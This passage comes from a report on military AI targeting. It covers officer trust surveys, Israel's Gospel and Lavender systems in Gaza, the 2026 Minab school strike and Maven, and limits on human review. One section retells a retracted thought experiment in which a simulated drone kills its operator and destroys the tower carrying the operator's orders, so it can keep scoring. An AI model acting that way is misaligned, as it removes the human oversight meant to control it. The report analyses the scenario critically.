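Serving officers have good reason to keep stronger doubts to themselves, since publicly attacking the defense secretary's policy could end their careers. Corn, Simpson and Korsak all spoke after leaving their posts, and the Israeli intelligence officers who described AI targeting in Gaza to journalists mostly did so anonymously. Bradley expressed his caution as loyalty to the law of armed conflict, which no defense secretary could easily object to. So the number of serving officers who publicly criticise AI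 is a poor guide to how many have doubts.

### The drone that never killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave a warning that became famous for the wrong reason. He told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying enemy missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to strike. When the operator refused permission, Hamilton said, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. He said that after its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

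News outlets around the world repeated the story as a real test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The Air Force had never run such a simulation, and he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still thought the outcome plausible.

The episode was a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how any military system behaves. It does make a fair point, that a machine built to maximise a score may treat its supervisor as an obstacle. But in 2026 Korsak and Simpson were worried about different problems, old data and hurried staffs. Neither requires a machine to disobey anyone, since a targeting program can do exactly what its operators ask and still put the wrong building at the top of the list.

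### What makes senior officers trust a system

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what American officers want from AI. Lushenko is an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In October 2023 he surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from classes at such colleges, so these officers will influence how it buys and uses AI.

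He used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Asking people directly how much they care about civilian casualties would not reveal much, because nearly everyone would say "a great deal". Lushenko instead asked each officer to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. He then described the technology by nine features, and chose the details of each at random:

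- where it operates: on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection, relaying communications or protecting troops
- its precision
- its autonomy, from manual control to full autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of American soldiers it saves
- its contribution to the mission
- whether it is subject to no regulation, US regulation or international regulation
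- which other country has adopted it, for example China or France

The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), then did the same for eight more random combinations of features. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Because the features were combined at random, he could, for example, compare the average rating of fully autonomous systems with that of systems under shared control and attribute the difference to autonomy.

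The sample was small. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment, reports nearly 100 high-quality responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. Collecting nine ratings from each person makes the averages more precise, but it doesn't measure the views of officers who weren't surveyed. Lushenko calls the group a convenience sample and says it does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy.

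Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each effect in the table below is the average change in trust when one feature moves from its baseline level to another. The last column gives each effect on the original scale that the officers used.

| Feature | Baseline | Change in trust (0 to 1) | Change in points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 | −1.2 |
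| Full autonomy | Control shared by person and machine | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Use for intelligence collection | Use for strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian harm had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. They trusted a system less once it caused more than 20–22 civilian deaths, however much it contributed to the mission. Saving American soldiers also mattered to them, but less. One officer would accept civilian casualties as long as the system saved at least as many US soldiers. That standard differs from the legal test of proportionality and would allow some strikes that the law forbids.

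The size of each effect depends on the range that Lushenko offered, so the results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about autonomy. His casualty figures began at 0–2 and went up to at least 200–220, and a narrower range would presumably have produced a smaller effect. He also told the officers how many civilians the system harmed, which a real commander rarely knows before a strike and may never learn afterwards. If officers would stop trusting a system that kills many civilians, they have a strong reason to want tests that reveal this before anyone uses it.

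The results on autonomy are more relevant to the dispute between the two camps. Officers trusted systems most when a person and a machine shared control, and trusted purely manual operation less, so they didn't simply want more human control. They objected mainly to autonomous killing. The combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by 0.12. One officer set an unusually clear condition, wanting precision above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". That is far above the roughly 60 per cent that Maven achieved in the 18th Airborne Corps's tests, although the officer had autonomous weapons in mind and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

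Lushenko stresses international oversight, and one officer argued that it was important for making sure that forces comply with international law and not only American law. Yet average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, a difference too small to mean anything. The officers seem to have wanted regulation, whoever imposed it. Lushenko suggests one reason is that approval by political authorities may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. That reason has little to do with civilians, and a rule that protects commanders may or may not protect civilians too.

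Adoption by China or Russia made no measurable difference to officers' trust. Competition with those countries is a central argument for Coffman and others who want to hurry, and it may well be a good reason to build a system. But an officer can't judge whether the American program works from the fact that China has a similar one. One respondent trusted a technology less if China had it, because the Chinese might also have developed ways to counter it.

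The average scores also don't suggest that these officers oppose AI. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 and systems with the highest civilian casualties averaged 0.47. These averages come from random combinations of features, some of them absurd, such as a communications relay that kills civilians, so they don't show how officers would rate a real product. Still, Lushenko's description of officers as sceptical fits their individual comments better than their scores.

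The experiment is also only loosely related to targeting software, because no officer had to decide whether to believe a list of targets on a screen. The scenario described the army adopting a "military technology" in a large war, and most officers probably pictured a weapon or a drone. Lushenko presents his results in the 2026 article as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis, and writes about trust on the battlefield in the 2024 account.

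### Younger officers and lower standards

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students as officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the war-college officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

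If this is right, the people most likely to use the software in a few years are also the most tolerant of its mistakes. Cadets have never had to explain a mistaken strike, and some may become more careful after a few years in a targeting cell. But a force can't count on that, so it would be risky to let each unit or user set the acceptable error rate.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

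In a separate experiment at the same two colleges, also in October 2023, officers supported some uses of AI that they did not trust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) describes randomly dividing the officers into five groups. Four groups read about AI that helped with either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth group read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

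Officers were most wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Compared with the fifth group, their trust in it was 18.8 per cent lower and their support 18.3 per cent lower. With human oversight, trust in strategic AI was only 10.5 per cent lower. But support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the fifth group, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

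Lushenko thinks this means officers may feel obliged to go along with a kind of warfare they don't believe in, because army and navy plans depend on it. He thinks they expect AI to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which senior leaders consider the key to beating a strong enemy. That is plausible, but a less troubling explanation is that officers may support adopting a technology before they trust it. A pilot can support buying a new aircraft long before she would trust it in combat, because the purchase pays for the test flights. The officers were rating a technology in a scenario and were not asked to approve a strike.

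Either way, the finding weakens a common reassurance, because people who hear officials say that commanders have approved a system are likely to assume that those commanders also trust it. Bradley's condition was that the person who decides to use force must have confidence in how the system will behave. An officer does not meet that condition by approving a system because doctrine calls for it or because everyone expects the enemy to have one.

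Lushenko also found that officers with more education trusted AI less, while those who feared falling behind in an arms race trusted it more. The arms race finding is compatible with the conjoint experiment, in which adoption by adversaries had no effect. In that experiment he varied the adopting country at random, whereas here he compared officers who already held different beliefs. Those who worried about an arms race may have had a higher opinion of AI from the start.

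### Officers in other countries

Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a 2019 survey by two Australian researchers of officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* puts the number surveyed at 800, which makes this the largest of these surveys. The researchers asked trainees whether they would be willing to deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission, and varied how far the robots could think and act on their own. Most trainees answered "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" for the most independent machines, and only a minority were willing to deploy alongside systems that could apply force independently.

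The Australian trainees sound much warier than the American cadets of 2023, but they were asked a different question. Serving beside an armed robot puts the trainee's own life at risk, whereas an American cadet rating a technology on a questionnaire could more easily think about the mission. The Australian answers are good evidence of unease about autonomous weapons, but a poor guide to attitudes toward software like Maven, which is used in a headquarters far from the people it might harm.

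Finnish officers have more experience, and they are preparing for a possible war with a neighbour. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. They received 134 responses, a 69 per cent response rate, from officers with roughly ten to fifteen years of service. This sample represents its target group much better than Lushenko's, but the questions covered military AI and cyber operations in general, not targeting. The officers had to assume that the law allowed each proposed use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons for saying no.

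One question was whether advanced AI could manage a limited operation on its own and give orders to soldiers. Many officers wrote that a human must remain responsible for lethal force, for ethical reasons and because someone must answer for it under criminal law. Others could imagine exceptions, arguing that AI could issue the order as well as a person could when the situation leaves practically no alternative. A few would let AI command autonomous systems but not people.

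The officers were less supportive of limits on what AI may be used for. When Turunen and Keinonen proposed restricting it to routine data collection and monitoring, several replied that this would deliberately weaken Finland's own forces. By the autumn of 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, arguing that restraint would give the adversary the advantage. The change may partly reflect who was on the course, since these were different students from those of 2023, but the later group had also seen two more years of Russia's war in Ukraine.

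Finnish officers still set conditions, and theirs are close to Korsak's. Many said they would rely directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if the system had been through enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person, while others trusted it "not yet completely". Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding tasks as long as a human stays "on the loop", which usually means supervising the system and stepping in when necessary. This is a weaker safeguard than Bradley's human in the loop, though many of the officers wanted a person to have the last word.

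Turunen and Keinonen write that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority" if it gives the enemy a significant advantage. That is their own judgement, and it goes further than the officers' answers require. A Finnish officer has practical reasons to ask for a tested system, because a program that directs artillery fire at the wrong place wastes shells that a small army can't spare and reveals where its guns are.

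They also see a parallel between Finland and the United States: officers in both countries give adversaries' use of AI as a reason to develop it. This fits Lushenko's finding that officers' support for AI can differ from their trust in it. A threat from Russia or China can persuade officers that they need AI, but they want tests and explanations to persuade them that a particular system works.

The British evidence is thinner. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people who lead the adoption of AI. It lists technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies among the main difficulties of bringing AI into battlefield command. It also predicts that AI will change how command posts work and how soldiers see themselves. Interviews like these are useful for identifying concerns, but they can't show how common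 those concerns are.

Lushenko says that senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College judge AI by much the same factors as his American respondents, citing a 2025 study by Miron, Sattler and colleagues. But the study's title refers to "human augmentation", which normally means enhancing soldiers themselves, with drugs, implants or powered suits, for example. Officers' views on implants are a weak guide to whether they would trust an AI-generated list of targets, so the British result adds little to the American one.

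### How widely officers hold these views

The two camps disagree about whether a force should have to test its targeting software, train its reviewers and set written limits before using the software in war, but none of these researchers put that question to a representative sample of officers. Their surveys therefore can't show whether most American officers agree with Korsak or with Hegseth. They do support the narrower claim that officers and cadets in the United States, Australia and Finland are more comfortable with AI when a person keeps some control over lethal force. The American and Finnish officers also want evidence of accuracy or reliability, which was Bradley's point in Tampa.

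Even that claim rests on what people say about hypothetical systems. An officer who insists on human control in a questionnaire may still approve a machine's suggestion when tired and facing a long queue of them. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An experiment in which West Point cadets identified targets and then received advice comes closer to measuring behaviour.

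The surveys also predate the war in Iran, in which the United States used AI to help select thousands of targets. Lushenko's war-college officers answered in October 2023, and the latest Finnish responses date from 2025. The war could have changed opinions in either direction. Officers who watched Maven clear a backlog that would once have taken weeks may now trust it more, while others may have become more cautious after an American strike hit an Iranian school, though it is not clear that AI contributed to that mistake.

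## What is known of AI's part in civilian deaths in Gaza and Iran

Critics who blame AI for civilian deaths usually point to Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, or to the American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Both armed forces used AI to find targets in those campaigns. That doesn't settle whether AI caused any of the deaths, partly because people who say it did can mean at least three things:

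- Misidentification: the software takes a civilian for a fighter, or a civilian building for a military one. In the invented example of the building at the edge of town, it mistakes a telephone company's aerials for an army's.
- Inherited error: a person made the mistake and the software passed it on. The database still lists a command post that moved out two years ago, and the program puts the building on the strike list.
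- Volume: the software is no worse than the analysts, but it lets the force strike more often. If 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, 100 strikes produce 2 mistakes and 1,000 strikes produce 20.

Each claim calls for a different remedy. Better recognition software would reduce misidentification but would not correct an outdated database entry. To offset a tenfold rise in strikes, a force would have to cut its error rate to a tenth of what it was. The claim about volume also assumes that AI increases the total number of strikes. If staff without AI would have attacked the same thousand targets over three months instead of a day, AI has changed when the mistakes happen but not their number, although three months would have given staff more time to find them.

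### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used two systems in Gaza that became widely known, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. In November 2023 the military said on its website that Gospel automatically extracts intelligence and gives a recommendation to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, who had been chief of staff until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas staff had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

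Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published with its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members. It then searched for people with similar features, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Somebody had to choose how high a score made a person a suspect. At one point the list of suspected militants contained about 37,000 people.

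The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its general use, and officers no longer had to look at the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

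The officers said the other 10 per cent included police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Some of the software's errors began with the people who trained it. One officer said the team that trained Lavender had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry among its examples of Hamas operatives. A program that learns from such examples will misidentify more civil servants as operatives.

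In the first weeks of the war, the officers said, the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and sometimes allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. Staff used another program, called "Where's Daddy?", to learn when a man marked as a target had entered his family home, and the air force often bombed the home at night. Sometimes he had left before the bomb fell, so the strike killed only his family or neighbours.

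### What the Israeli military denies

In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders did not approve strikes that would cause excessive civilian harm. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

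The two sides agree that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff used it. They disagree about whether it scored people and how carefully anyone checked the results. The officers' account of the scoring is more convincing. A few days later The Guardian reported on a talk from early 2023 in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a program that had done much the same thing in 2021. It started from known Hamas members, ranked other people by their similarity to them and applied a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. His talk can't show what staff did in the autumn of 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a terrorist.

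The evidence for hasty checking is weaker. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, and other units may have worked differently. The officers recalled the 10 per cent error rate from the army's own sample, and no outsider has been able to examine how the army decided that a name was correct.

### The limits that commanders set

If the 10 per cent figure is right, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. That isn't a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. It also leaves out most of the civilians at risk, who lived with or near the marked men.

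Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on men at home whom software has marked as militants. Ten of the men are not militants, and each strike kills five bystanders, a quarter of the highest limit the officers described for junior militants. The strikes kill 510 civilians: 10 wrongly marked men and 500 bystanders. Software that made no mistakes would have prevented ten of the strikes and saved 60 people. Halving the number of bystanders killed in each strike would have saved 250.

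These numbers are invented, but they show why later reporting shifted its focus from the software to officers' orders. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, published by The New York Times in December 2024, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, the high command gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian harm, and could sometimes risk about five lives. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed but that its methods still followed the law.

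According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for general use about two weeks after that order, so the software can't have been the reason for the order. The army also chose Lavender's cut-off score. One officer who spoke to Abraham said the number of targets kept changing, depending on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. Lowering it made the list longer and added more people with weak links to Hamas or none.

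Gaza therefore best supports the claim that AI increases the volume of targets. Kochavi, who had reason to be proud of Gospel, described an enormous increase in targets, and the army attacked them faster than analysts could plausibly have identified them by hand. But the additional targets led to additional deaths because commanders had raised the limit on civilian deaths per strike. Under the old limit, many strikes on junior militants at home would not have been approved, however many names Lavender produced.

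The officers' accounts also support the misidentification claim, but the military denies them, and no public evidence links any particular person's death to a wrong score. Gaza's health ministry counted nearly 15,000 people killed before the truce of late November 2023. No one has published how many of them died in strikes that began with either system.

### How a school became a target

Far more is known about the strike in Minab, although the Pentagon has published none of it. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of the base. The wall between the school and the base was built some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

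Most of what is known about the planning comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), carried in the Los Angeles Times. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

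In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left staff less time to finalise targets. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its target list. Its officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026). Staff also entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

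95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls the strike on the Iranian school the deadliest reported strike of the war. There is no final count of the dead. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Airwars, which records civilian deaths by name, documented the victims and puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100 in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

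English-language sources report Iranian state media's figure of 168 differently. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total number of dead, but Lyngaas gives it as the number of children, and KEYT, a Californian television station, reports 168 children and 14 adults. Someone may have turned a total into a count of children. The independent counts make the lower figures for children more likely. UN investigators attribute at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as Drop Site's minimum.

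### Who has admitted what

At first nobody took responsibility. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the army knew of no Israeli strikes in the area, and President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible. On 11 March several newspapers reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the reason, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

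The full investigation began in March, and investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures going back years. Members of Congress replied in July that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account, according to Egypt Independent (2026). That month Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

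In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have come out by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing, even though officials have described it as all but complete for months, so the 30-day deadline may never start.

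The only published official finding comes from the United Nations. On 17 September its fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged in an attack on the base next door. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they also found that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

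The UN experts say the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas leaks from the Pentagon's investigation describe a building that had kept its old label as a "Revolutionary Guard facility". Both could be true, since a report of a commander there would sound plausible to anyone who trusted the label. But new intelligence would have given the staff a separate reason to check who was in the building that morning.

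### What Maven did at Minab

In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was unclear whether AI had played any role in the mistake. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg have since said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

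Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. That may accurately describe the contract, and Maven seems to have processed a wrong entry as it would have processed a correct one. But after the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said it has already caught some anomalies. If so, Minab was not the only faulty entry, and engineers could have built such a check before the war.

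Three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that platform was Maven, this is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which staff waited for a warning that never came. If it was a separate program, both accounts may be right, and staff may have dismissed alerts in one system while trusting another to catch what they missed.

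The difference matters for Corn's question of whether it was reasonable to rely on the system. An officer who assumed, without being told, that the software checked the age of its records has a weak defence, but his commanders share the fault if they never explained what it could do. An officer who dismissed a warning doesn't have even that defence. All these accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom may prefer to blame the software, the staffing cuts or the pace the White House demanded.

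On present evidence, the error at Minab began when people failed to update the database, and the old label passed through Maven to the missiles. No public account suggests that a recognition program examined the playground and classified it as military. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, also considers outdated intelligence a more likely cause than AI itself. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan is more worried about the pressure to produce targets quickly from imperfect data.

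Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had Maven. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Staff working from paper lists could also have put the Minab school on the target list. But the software may have eliminated hours of manual review in which an analyst might have opened a recent satellite image.

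That is also why the volume claim only partly fits Iran. AI clearly helped to raise the number of strikes. Lyngaas quotes General Kurilla as saying that Central Command built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor used it against Iran. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) say Maven also helped staff choose the weapons. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) notes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State.

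But one known mistake isn't enough to test the volume claim. That would take a count of how many of those 4,000 strikes hit the wrong target, and no such count is public. The claim also assumes that the error rate stays constant as strikes increase. If the investigators are right that haste contributed to the mistake at Minab, the claim may understate the number of mistakes, because hurried staff presumably make more of them per strike.

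### The strikes in Iraq that nobody can trace

Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, writes that the Pentagon was asked about American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians. The Pentagon answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

Marijan cites a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. She describes him as the first publicly known victim of an air strike for which officials acknowledged using AI to help with targeting.

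The accounts are compatible if the acknowledgement covered a series of strikes and the Pentagon's answer concerned individual ones. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that computer vision had helped to find targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. An official could truthfully say that without being able to tell which targets had come from the software. Al-Rawi's family would then know that AI contributed to the operation that killed him, but not whether it was used to pick the place where he died.

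Without that record, nobody can show that the software was to blame. An investigator would need to know what data the program received, what it proposed and with what confidence, and what the analyst then looked at before accepting or changing the proposal. The program may have been decisive if it found the building and the analyst only approved the proposal, but it added little if the analyst had already found the building by other means. The final target file could look the same in both cases.

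The Pentagon can't show that the software wasn't at fault either. It says that humans make the decisions, and it can name the commander who approved a strike, but it can't show that the target was sound before the file reached him. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault at Minab, where investigators could trace the entry through the system. The same statement would mean very little in Iraq, where the record is missing and there would be no evidence whether or not the software was at fault.

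The gap also makes it hard to test the argument that AI protects civilians by getting through intelligence that analysts have no time to read. The Pentagon would have to compare the share of mistaken strikes among targets found with AI and among those found without it, which it can't do if it doesn't know which targets are which. Marijan wants armed forces to document the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers so that outsiders can review them. Recording only whether AI was used would not be enough, since one program may label the drone video, another may match it with an old database entry and a third may rank the result. In the Minab strike, the error was in the database entry, which a yes-or-no record would not have shown.

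## Whether human review catches wrong targets

Pentagon officials usually answer worries about AI targeting by saying that people make the decisions. In the invented example, that protects the family in the cellar only if the person deciding would notice that the enemy staff left the building two years ago. The law requires a commander to do what is feasible to verify a target, but gives little guidance on how thorough the check must be. Lyngaas reports that the law also puts no explicit limits on where a force may use AI in the kill chain. Legal experts told him that the speed of these systems raises new questions about when and how often a person has to be involved.

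### What a reviewer needs

Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified on 16 September 2026 that an approval button does not demonstrate human control. She was speaking at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that she asked whether the person approving a system's recommendation has the time, information and ability to challenge it.

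Her point applies directly to Maven. According to Hvylya, operators click through Target Workbench to approve or disapprove targets, put them in order and send instructions straight to weapons systems. A click can follow careful review, as a judge's signature follows a trial, but the click itself shows only that somebody agreed. The quality of the review depends on what that person did beforehand.

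For the building at the edge of town, the reviewer would need time to open the file and see how old the command-post entry is. She would need evidence that doesn't come from that entry, such as a recent photograph or an intercepted call. She would need the skill to tell a telephone company's aerials from an army's, and to know which mistakes the software tends to make. She would also need the authority to refuse, even if headquarters wanted the building hit on the first night. She would need all four together, because extra time won't reveal the error if she has only the old entry to read, and finding the error won't protect the building if she can't delay the strike.

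Ukrainian units often lack the people, as well as the time, to review targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion essay, describes a brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week, and frontline units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Replacements presumably have less experience in recognising wrong targets. The essay warns that a force can still require a person to authorise each attack while the number of targets grows beyond what any operator can review. Its examples are mostly about drones at the front, and it does not count wrong approvals. The same problem could still occur when staff at a headquarters review a list of buildings.

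### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The pace of the war with Iran has persuaded many people that nobody could have checked the targets properly. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials think the AI systems largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may be unable to keep up. The figure most often used to support this view is 2,000 targets in 96 hours, from Cameron Stanley's sworn declaration. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes Stanley as crediting Maven with making that pace possible.

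Over the 96 hours (5,760 minutes), the force hit a target every 2.9 minutes on average. A single officer who reviewed every target without sleeping would have had 2.9 minutes for each. If 20 teams had shared the work around the clock, each team would have had 100 targets and about 58 minutes per target. Stanley's statement is consistent with either arrangement.

Review also takes place in stages. Many targets can be under review at once, so forces can strike targets at a high rate even if each review takes a long time. A target that US forces struck on the third day of the war may have been under review since January.

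The time available to review each target depends heavily on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon hasn't supplied. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). If 1 per cent of them had spent 12 hours a day reviewing targets, they would have had 24 working hours for each of the 2,000. That figure is surely far too high, since the system's users have many other jobs.

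Extra analysts wouldn't help, however, if a few senior officers had to approve every target. If four commanders had each worked 12 hours a day and split the 2,000 approvals between them, they would have had less than six minutes for each. That might be enough time to read a good summary, but the commander would depend on the person or software that wrote it.

Targets prepared before the war would have reduced the staff's workload mainly in the first days, but the strikes continued at a high rate. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks". O'Connor gives the same figure for the first month, or one target every 3.3 minutes. Over a month, staff would increasingly have had to find and check new targets nearly as fast as forces struck them. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000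 targets a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Reviewers must have given each target less attention, unless the number of qualified reviewers also rose or the software saved them a great deal of work.

Stanley's silence about human review doesn't show that there was none, since he had no particular reason to describe it. He made his declaration in an environmental lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok model the Pentagon uses in Maven. He stressed "greatly increased operational efficiency" because he was trying to convince the court that the armed forces need the data centre. According to the campaigning news site Common Dreams, he identified none of the 2,000 targets.

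To find out whether review was hasty, an investigator would want to know:

- when each reviewer opened a target's file and when they approved it
- which images and reports they looked at in between
- how many reviewers were on duty, and how many targets each of them handled
- how many targets they rejected or sent back, and why
- which approved targets later turned out to be wrong

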